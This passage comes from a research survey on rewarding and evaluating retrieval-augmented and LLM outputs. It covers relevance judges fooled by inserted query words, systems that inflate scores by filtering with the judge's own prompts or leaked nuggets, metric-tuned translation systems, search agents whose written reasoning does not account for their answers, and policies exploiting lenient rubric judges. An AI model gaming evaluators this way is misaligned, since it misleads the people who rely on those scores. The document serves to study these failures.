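Adding a faithfulness score may not solve the problem. Suppose the reward is the average of faithfulness and relevance. A guess with a relevance of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.45, because no passage supports it and its faithfulness is 0. An admission of not knowing has a relevance of 0 and contains no statements to check, so its reward depends on a default faithfulness value in the code, which the developer may not have thought much about. If the default is 1, the admission gets 0.5, slightly more than the guess. If the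 default is 0, the admission gets 0, and the model could learn to guess.

### When search systems use the judge's own labels

A judge that reads the question and the text together doesn't need generated questions, but words repeated from the question can mislead it too. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* reports that inserting the words of a search query into random and irrelevant passages led many language models to label them relevant. A publisher could use the same trick to try to get a RAG system to retrieve a page.

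UMBRELA, an openly available tool modelled on the relevance assessor of Microsoft's Bing search engine, provides more evidence on optimising against a relevance judge. It prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. In TREC's 2024 RAG test, the organisers used it to score 75 search systems and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human grades. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, and the organisers concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual grading.

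Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disputed this in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They simulated what would happen if every system's last step was to reorder its retrieved passages according to UMBRELA's grades. They then scored the reordered lists twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with human grades.

The scores were normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of a list. With gₖ for the grade of the passage at rank k, a common version is

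DCG = Σₖ gₖ / log₂(k + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Reordering can improve a list and distort its score at the same time. In an invented example, a judge grades passages A, B and C as 3, 2 and 0, while people grade them 2, 3 and 0.

| Order of passages | NDCG by the judge's grades | NDCG by human grades |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A (original system) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| A, B, C (same system, reordered by the judge's grades) | 1.00 | 0.91 |
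| B, A, C (another system) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The reordering is a real improvement, because both the judge and the people label C irrelevant. But the judge now gives a perfect score to the list people would put second, and a lower score to the one they would put first. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes this as a ceiling, because when a language model's labels are treated as correct, no system can score higher than one that matches its labels completely.

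Clarke and Dietz found both effects in the TREC data. Reordering results by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the systems' scores under human assessment, so UMBRELA was useful for ranking. But reordering also made UMBRELA a much less reliable measure of the systems. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 by its grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades, and the UMBRELA and human rankings of systems agreed less than before.

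| Systems compared | τ before reordering | τ after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

When τ falls from 0.85 to 0.63, the share of system pairs that UMBRELA and the human assessors order differently rises from about 8% to 18%. Dietz and colleagues later summarised the result as a fall from 0.89 to 0.63, but the 0.89 covers all 75 systems, including weak ones that are easy to tell apart. After reordering, τ was 0.38 among the top ten systems and −0.40 among the top five, which means that UMBRELA reversed the human assessors' order for seven of the ten pairs in the top five.

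Agreement among the best systems was already poor before the reordering, so the reordering explains only part of their low agreement afterward. People had graded results for only 27 queries, which makes comparisons of a few similar systems especially uncertain. The simulation is also a worst case because the reordering and the scoring used the same grades, whereas developers who ran UMBRELA themselves would get slightly different ones.

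Two systems that Clarke's team entered in the test suggest that the outcome depends on how a developer uses the judge. One reordered the organisers' standard ranking using a language model's relevance grades, which lifted it from ninth to fourth place under human assessment and from seventh to third under UMBRELA. The team designed the other to exploit automatic scoring. It pooled documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. This system placed fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment.

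### Crucible and its judge

Dietz and colleagues extended this kind of test from lists of passages to complete reports. They designed Crucible, the nugget-based RAG system described in the first section, around a judge called AutoARGUE. For each sentence of a report, AutoARGUE prompts a language model to decide whether the sentence correctly answers any nugget question and whether the cited document supports it. It then calculates four scores:

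nugget recall = nuggets covered / all nuggets

nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences

relevant sentences = sentences that cover a nugget / all sentences

citation support = supported citations / all citations

The material came from a 2024 TREC test with 19 report requests and ten million news documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian, each with an English machine translation. TREC's assessors wrote 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model.

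Crucible's nuggets take the same question-and-answer form as the assessors'. For each question, Crucible extracts sentences from 20 retrieved documents, keeps those with the highest confidence and cites the source of each. For a request about lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller sold by Bayer, one of Crucible's questions was how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost. The sentence it wrote in reply also covered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits allege.

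Dietz and colleagues tested what a developer could gain from three kinds of inside knowledge: the measures, the judge's prompts and the assessors' nuggets.

| What the developer knows | How Crucible uses it | Effect on AutoARGUE's scores |
|---|---|---|
| The measures | Builds reports from nuggets and citations | 16 to 100% higher than GINGER, depending on the measure |
| The citation prompt | Drops sentences that fail the judge's citation check | Citation support up 18 to 20% |
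| The nugget prompt | Drops sentences that cover none of Crucible's own nuggets, according to the judge | Nugget density up 11 to 140%, relevant sentences up 3 to 7% |
| The assessors' nuggets | Replaces its own nuggets with them | Nugget recall up 44 to 59% |
| The prompts and the nuggets | Filters sentences and uses the assessors' nuggets | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

The evidence on the effect of knowing the measures is the weakest, because Crucible and GINGER differ in many ways and Crucible's lead may partly reflect better engineering. The comparisons of prompts and nuggets are easier to interpret because they change one part of the same system. The filters can only remove sentences, so nugget recall usually fell when Crucible used them with its own nuggets. A developer who looked only at density and citation support would miss that loss.

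Crucible and AutoARGUE also ran on the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B. A sentence that the model rated as well supported while writing the report was therefore likely to pass when the same model graded it. The gains might have been smaller with a different model as the judge.

### How much of the gain is real?

An invented example shows how filtering with the judge's own check can improve a report and inflate its score. Suppose the cited documents really support 80 of 100 candidate sentences. The judge accepts 95% of the supported sentences and 30% of the unsupported ones. Before filtering, it reports

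citation support = (80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.30) / 100 = (76 + 6) / 100 = 0.82

The filter keeps the 82 sentences that the judge accepted. If the judge gives the same verdicts again, measured support rises 18 points to 1.00. True support rises only 13 points, to 76/82, or 0.93. The filter also discards four supported sentences and keeps six unsupported ones that measured support cannot detect.

Researchers use the term circularity for this problem, in which a system produces its output using the same judgements later used to grade it. The score may rise because the output improved, but the rise is no longer evidence of improvement. Clarke and Dietz could separate the real gain from the inflation because they had human grades for the passages. Crucible's reports on the 19 requests had no full human evaluation. The research team compared two reports on a single request, one from the basic system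 and one that used the judge's prompts and the assessors' nuggets. Its members disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, because the basic report gave a wider range of figures on court cases and settlements.

The 2025 TREC results in the first section don't settle the question either, because the automated and human scores come from different tracks. Citation support was 0.97 to 0.99 for the filtered versions of Crucible when AutoARGUE graded it in the RAGTIME track, and 0.59 to 0.80 for the group's methods when people graded it in the RAG track. To measure the inflation directly, people and AutoARGUE would have to grade the same filtered reports.

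Other results from 2025 were more modest. In RAGTIME, improving Crucible's own list of nuggets raised nugget recall from 0.27 to 0.33. In a third track, DRAGUN, filtering sentences by nugget coverage raised support from 0.166 to 0.173, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With new requests and no access to the assessors' nuggets, Crucible scored far below the 0.97 to 0.99 of the earlier experiment.

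Access to the nuggets inflates results differently from access to the prompts. Dietz and colleagues found that the sentences they inspected by hand did cover the assessors' nuggets. A report that contains every fact the assessors wanted may well be good for that request. But this is no reason to expect equally good reports on new requests, for which Crucible must identify the important facts itself.

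### Can a system guess the nuggets?

In the experiment, Crucible received the assessors' exact list, which is the most extreme form of leak. A system could also come close to this by guessing what is on the list. For the Roundup request, Crucible came up on its own with the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay the plaintiff Dewayne Johnson. Dietz and colleagues don't claim that it could guess a whole list of human-written nuggets.

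Guessing what is on the list should be easier when a language model drafts it. In AutoNuggetizer, the tool that Pradeep and colleagues used for TREC's 2024 RAG test, GPT-4o reads relevant documents and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 short nuggets. The prompt is public, so a developer can run it on similar documents.

Pradeep and colleagues print samples of the nuggets for a question about how African rulers contributed to the slave trade. One list draws on documents that UMBRELA judged relevant, and another on documents chosen by human assessors. Three of the five sampled nuggets are nearly identical in both lists, including one about the exchange of slaves for firearms. Some overlap also remains after human editing. A nugget about how the rulers' cooperation enabled the trade on a large scale appears word for word in both the model's draft and the list that assessors had edited. This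 is only one question, but it illustrates why Dietz and colleagues worry more about predictable nuggets than about leaked prompts. A developer who used a similar model to plan reports could benefit from the overlap without knowing it.

### Keeping part of the evaluation independent

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares a circular evaluation to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. She argues that the problem comes from using the same approach to write and to grade, so a more capable judge would not solve it. Asking people to approve a model's proposals is not a reliable safeguard either, since people who see the model's answer first tend to go along with it.

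Her prototype therefore has people decide what matters before a model makes any suggestions. An expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes. A language model rewrites each note as a clear question and previews which answers would match it. The expert can revise the wording, and labels the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model does the final matching.

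The "avoid" label could help with padding, because it lets an expert penalise off-topic material instead of just giving it no credit. But the expert has to foresee the padding or find it in the sample answers. Those answers may also bias the list towards information that current systems already provide. Dietz describes the prototype but doesn't test whether its scores remain reliable when developers optimise for them.

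People wrote all the nuggets in the Crucible experiment, but the scores still reached 0.97 to 0.99 once the system had them. Human authorship makes nuggets harder to guess, but they also have to stay secret, and so does the judge's matching prompt. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms such as TIRA, which can run submitted systems on test material that the developers never see. This keeps the test reusable but makes it harder for outsiders to inspect the nuggets and find mistakes in them.

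Keeping a judge's labels, prompts or nuggets secret protects a final test better than it protects a training reward. In the experiments with UMBRELA and Crucible, the researchers needed this information to reorder passages, filter sentences and change lists of nuggets, which they did without reinforcement learning or any other change to the language models. A policy trained with reinforcement learning doesn't need it, because the policy receives the judge's score for every answer it samples and can learn from those scores alone which answers score well.

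## Is it safer to reward a match with a known answer or reference text?

Checkers and judges have to decide whether an answer is good, and a policy can learn which bad answers they accept. When a correct answer is already available, software can compare the model's answer with it, so a confident tone or flattery earns no reward. But the comparison covers only the final text, which may reveal little about how the model arrived at it.

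### Matching a short answer

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines the two usual scores. Both start by converting the texts to lower case and removing punctuation. Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to any accepted answer, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision and recall in the same way as VeriScore's F1@K. Here, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the known answer, and recall is the share of words in the known answer that also occur in the model's answer.

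Take the question of who was chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge, with "Joseph Strauss" as the only accepted answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Strauss | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| Joseph Baermann Strauss | Yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| Its chief engineer was Joseph Strauss | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Joseph Smith | No | 0 | 0.50 |

Exact match prevents several exploits from the earlier sections. A fluent sentence with the wrong year for the first Super Bowl scores 0, and so does a copied passage or a string of true generalities. Exact match mostly errs by rejecting correct answers that are worded differently, such as the engineer's full name. In training, this teaches the model to write short answers in the expected form, which does little harm if people want short answers. F1 gives partial credit, but here it scores a wrong name as high as a correct sentence.

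### Guesses and missing answers

Exact match also rewards lucky guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Under GRPO, one lucky guess among eight samples gets an advantage of about +2.6, while the seven failures get about −0.4 each. The update reinforces the reasoning that preceded the lucky guess, whether or not it was sound. A developer can subtract a penalty w for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − w(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only if p is above w/(1 + w), or one half when w is 1.

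Some agents stop answering instead. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) used F1 as the reward for Search-R1, a model that learns to query a search engine before it answers. Training collapsed, mainly because the agent stopped giving answers. A missing answer and a wrong one both score 0, so not answering never scores higher than guessing. The collapse was therefore a failure of training rather than reward hacking. Subtracting 0.1 when the agent didn't search, and another 0.1 when it didn't answer, prevented the collapse. However, the second penalty also makes guessing score higher than not answering when the agent has found no evidence.

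Small bonuses can also make the reward hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared exact match, F1, and F1 plus a 0.1 bonus for a well-formed answer. In one set of runs, the highest training rewards were 0.216, 0.314 and 0.358 respectively, but the highest exact-match rates were 21.6%, 21.9% and 20.5%. The third reward was higher because it gave credit for well-formed wrong answers.

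### Right answers with unfaithful reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines what search agents do before they answer. These agents alternate between writing out their reasoning, sending queries and reading the retrieved text. The standard version of Search-R1 learned from exact match alone. ReSearch, a similar agent, also learned from the outcome, not the steps.

Zhou and colleagues define three kinds of faithfulness. Think-search faithfulness means that a query follows from a gap in the agent's knowledge that its reasoning has just identified. Information-think faithfulness means that the reasoning after a search properly uses the retrieved text. Think-answer faithfulness means that the last block of reasoning supports the final answer. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a simple text search checked the third by looking for the answer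 in the last block of reasoning. Natural Questions contains ordinary search queries, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents. All figures are percentages.

| Agent and question set | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 48.0 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
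| ReSearch, Natural Questions | 39.6 | 86.9 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| Search-R1 with format reward, Natural Questions | 48.8 | 90.6 | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| Search-R1 with format reward, HotpotQA | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |

The standard agents' searches usually matched their reasoning, but 29 to 44% of the time the agents did not use the results properly. The version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting was far worse. It often went straight from one set of passages to the next query until it reached the search limit and had to answer. On Natural Questions, its last block of reasoning contained the answer only 3% of the time, yet its exact-match score was slightly higher than the standard version's.

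The model may still have used the passages, since they remained in its input. The low scores show that the written reasoning doesn't account for the answer, which matters to anyone who reads that reasoning to check the answer.

### Adding faithfulness to the reward

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a combined reward:

R = exact match + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

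Claude was too slow and expensive to use in training, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments of information-think faithfulness. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the smaller model on 91. In early runs, accuracy fell slightly when the reward included the faithfulness terms from the start, so the researchers introduced them gradually after the first pass through the data. The table shows averages over seven question sets for runs with only the information-think term added.

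| Reward | Exact match (%) | Information-think (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Faithfulness added from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |
| Faithfulness added gradually | 44.7 | 69.7 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the second row as reward hacking, because the agent gained more faithfulness but less accuracy than with the gradual method. The evidence for this is thin, since exact match was no lower than without the faithfulness term, and the agent may really have become more faithful while exploring fewer ways to find answers.

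The faithfulness gains are also uncertain because the same model supplied the reward and measured the result. Two other results are more convincing. Three repeat runs of the gradual method scored 44.2 to 44.6% on exact match, all above the original agent. Think-answer faithfulness, which the text search measures, rose from 80.8% to 86.9%, although this version had no reward for it. The reward combining both terms did about as well, with 44.5% exact match.

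### Guessing and checking on science questions

A model can also reach the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking. The model guesses an answer or searches for one numerically, then checks that it fits, without deriving it. An automated judge found this in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to HLE, a collection of very hard questions. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across models.

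These rates are rough estimates. Experts labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry and considered 35.2% of them hacked. The automated judge caught only 61% of those, which is why Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But it flagged 32.4% of all solutions, so about a third of its flags must have been false alarms. Where false alarms outnumber missed cases, the true rate is lower than the reported rate.

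Which shortcuts count as faults is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied candidates until a set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. Yet a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer. The shortcut is a problem if the aim was to teach or test number theory, but not if someone only wants the primes. Guessing an answer that fits some of the conditions, without checking for other possibilities, is a more serious fault because the answer could easily be wrong.

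Telling models to avoid shortcuts, and to abstain when they had no valid derivation, lowered accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from hacked solutions and 6.0 from sound ones, so the instruction also suppressed legitimate work.

Ren and colleagues tested finished models, so any link between this behaviour and rewards for final answers is conjecture. The link is plausible because exact match gives a correct guess the same reward as a derived answer. A search agent that remembers the answer and then looks for a passage to confirm it would also get the full reward.

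### Overlap with a reference text

Two good translations or summaries are rarely identical, so exact match is of no use for longer texts. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, instead counts the sequences of one to four words that an output shares with one or more reference texts. With pₙ for the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, and equal weights for the four lengths,

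BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty stops a system from earning a high score with a few words that are likely to match. It is 1 for an output longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording the output contains.

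The reference in the first section is "The bridge opened in 1937 and its main span is 1,280 metres long." Changing 1,280 to 1,820 makes the sentence wrong but leaves 12 of 13 words, 10 of 12 two-word sequences, 8 of 11 three-word sequences and 7 of 10 four-word sequences intact, so its BLEU score is 0.79. The correct sentence "It opened in 1937, with a main span of 1,280 metres" scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Smoothing, a common adjustment, would raise this score slightly, but the wrong sentence would still score much higher.

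Researchers began using these metrics as rewards in the 2010s. When Google trained its translation system on a BLEU-like reward in 2016, BLEU rose but human raters saw no improvement. In 2017, researchers at Salesforce trained a summariser on one version of ROUGE alone. It scored higher on that version than their other models, but people found its summaries the least readable. Combining ROUGE with ordinary training on reference summaries gave more readable results. Training with these rewards was also often unstable.

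### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

More recent results are better. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) began by testing BLEU on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five model-written references per question, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% agreement of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with them 65.1% of the time. The references had to be good. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement was only 60.9%.

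They then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 instructions for which the models' first attempts had scored lowest on BLEU. Most of these were writing tasks. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
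| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, and each came within 2.4 points of its counterpart trained with the reward model. The BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher than its counterpart on VeriScore, a measure of factual accuracy, for two question sets, and about the same for a third.

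The human evaluation was less decisive. Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of pairs and may have chosen it more often than the BLEU-trained one.

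Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms for the difference from earlier attempts. The training made only one pass through the 5,000 instructions, so it doesn't show what heavier optimisation would do. BLEU also performed poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

Training also changed the answers' style in ways that BLEU did not obviously encourage. The BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which opened fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from the model's original training.

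### Translation systems tuned to the metrics that rank them

Translation researchers now rely more on learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. These can recognise a good paraphrase, but they also give a policy more to exploit than word counts do. The annual WMT translation contest evaluates systems with both learned metrics and human raters, so it can show what happens when developers optimise for the metrics.

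In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations. The human results appeared in November. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but was first or statistically tied for first in the human ranking for only two of 16. The table shows five translation directions in which it led the automatic ranking. Human scores are out of 100, and a range of places means the differences were too small to separate the systems.

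| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place with human raters | Its human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Its developers had used GRPO with two rewards: xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric, and GEMBA, a prompt for a language model judge, run on DeepSeek-V3. The automatic ranking averaged five metrics, including a smaller xCOMET model and GEMBA run on two other language models. None of the five was identical to a training reward, but these three were closely related to one. Changing the judge's underlying model evidently doesn't guarantee an independent test.

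The organisers say only that this training may explain the gap. Among systems that followed the contest's restrictions, the system was still the best in 10 language pairs, so optimising for the metrics did not prevent it from translating well. Someone would need to compare it with a version trained without these rewards to find out whether they made its translations worse or just raised the scores more than the quality. The Arabic result has a more specific explanation, which is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. The organisers think metrics that work without a reference would probably miss this error.

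Later figures suggest that learned metrics are losing their advantage. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reports how well metrics agreed with human raters at WMT in 2026, on a combined measure where 1 is perfect. The best language model judges reached about 0.83. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, reached 0.746, while the learned metric xCOMET reached 0.681. This could be because developers tune their systems to learned metrics, because the test texts were harder, or because the systems changed in other ways.

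### Rewards without a reference

Many languages have few reference translations, so developers use metrics that compare a translation directly with its source. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail, using an English sentence about gymnastics that a model should translate into Chinese. A Korean translation scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET. On MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to 0, the Korean translation scored −2.4 and an English paraphrase scored −3.1. Models trained on such scores sometimes ended up repeating the source sentence.

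CometKiwi-XL, another metric that uses only the source, does not have this fault. When the WMT organisers tested it, copied source text scored 0.23 and the human translations scored 0.55.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by adding two checks. A translation in the wrong language gets a reward of −25. Any other translation gets its MetricX score plus 20 times an F1 score for word alignment, which falls if the translation omits source words or adds material with no counterpart in the source. They report that models trained this way outperformed LLaMAX, a leading open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

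### The limits of the reference itself

A reference makes these shortcuts harder because it ties the reward to the wording or facts of one answer, and a generic sentence or a copy of the source seldom overlaps much with that answer. This protection lasts only while the reference is hidden from the model. Crucible, for example, got near-perfect scores when it used the assessors' nuggets.

Rewarding a match also makes the reference the definition of quality. BLEU scores a true detail missing from the reference the same as an invented one, since neither matches. If a language model wrote the reference, any mistakes in it count as correct. A rubric that lists what an answer should contain can leave the wording open, but a judge then has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

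Rewarding a system for matching a reference text could penalise it for improving on that text, even when the reference is professional work. At WMT in 2025, human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat them in 10.

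## Do stronger judges and detailed rubrics solve the problem?

A rubric breaks the question of whether an answer is good into smaller yes-or-no questions for a judge. Unlike a single overall grade, it ties the reward to particular facts. But the judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and the rubric may leave out something that matters. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect one can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

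### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge marks each criterion k as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Essential criteria have a weight w of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Each pitfall, such as misinformation, has a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the pitfall.

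Suppose the question about the opening and length of the Golden Gate Bridge has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the bridge opened in 1937 | 1.0 |
| States that the main span is 1,280 metres long and was the world's longest at the time | 0.7 |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 |

An answer that gives only the year and the length earns credit for the year and for avoiding false statements, so its reward is (1.0 + 0.9)/2.6, or 0.73. A lenient judge might also mark the span criterion as met because the length is right, which would raise the reward to 1.

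| Answer | Reward from a careful judge | Reward from a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Year and length | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Year, length and record | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Year, length and record, then a page of true facts about other bridges | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lenient judge gives no extra reward for mentioning the record. Neither judge penalizes the page about other bridges, because no criterion covers relevance or length.

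*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula to train a model that writes long answers from web searches. It gives undesirable features negative weights and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so "I don't know" would score 0 and the answer with the year and length would score 1.0/1.7, or 0.59. If the judge's verdicts are the same, the choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, because the two scores for any one question differ only by a constant shift and scale. Both cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

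Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics provided a better training reward than a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best medical model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall marks. To train the best model, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single mark, instead of marking each criterion separately. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded this comparison. The gain was smaller, at up to 7%, on multiple-choice science questions, which have known answers.

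### How often does the judge give undeserved credit?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), including Gunjal, studied what happens when training exploits such a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI), keeping everything else the same.

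A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results but never supplied the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The weak judge credited criteria that the panel rejected in 10% of cases in medicine and 20% in science, compared with about 5% for the strong judge.

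To track these errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they test the model on 300 questions and look for criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous test. Let Nₖ be 1 for such a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, and let Jₖ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Summing over all criteria and questions,

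exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 0.7, the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
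| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged about two thirds of the model's new credit to be undeserved. In runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, that share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

Some new credits may be accidental, because small changes in wording between two tests can flip a verdict. As real improvement slows, these flips make up a larger share of the new credits, which could explain part of the rise. They can't explain all of it, because the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

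Training with the weak judge still improved the model. On the medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, so the model lost about a fifth of its gain but remained better than before training. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak judge's reward didn't show when to stop training, but a diagnostic based on the model's own log-probabilities did.

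The panel is a better reference for the weak judge than for the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and failures. A perfect score is 100.

| Grader | Medical macro-F1 | Science macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
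| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the judge and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models on different rubrics, so these figures may not carry over exactly to the trained models.

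### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence describing why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three groups.

One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how a judge could wrongly mark this criterion as met.

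| Error | Share of cases | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy" |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because of normal changes in the blood" |
| Accepting an imprecise match | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes during pregnancy" |

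The partial answer leaves out the dilution, but the sentence about anaemia might lead a knowledgeable judge to fill in the missing explanation. The last answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. Such topical matches made up 21.1% of all cases, and most of the other imprecise matches involved a related but different concept. The Eiffel Tower example in the first section has the same fault.

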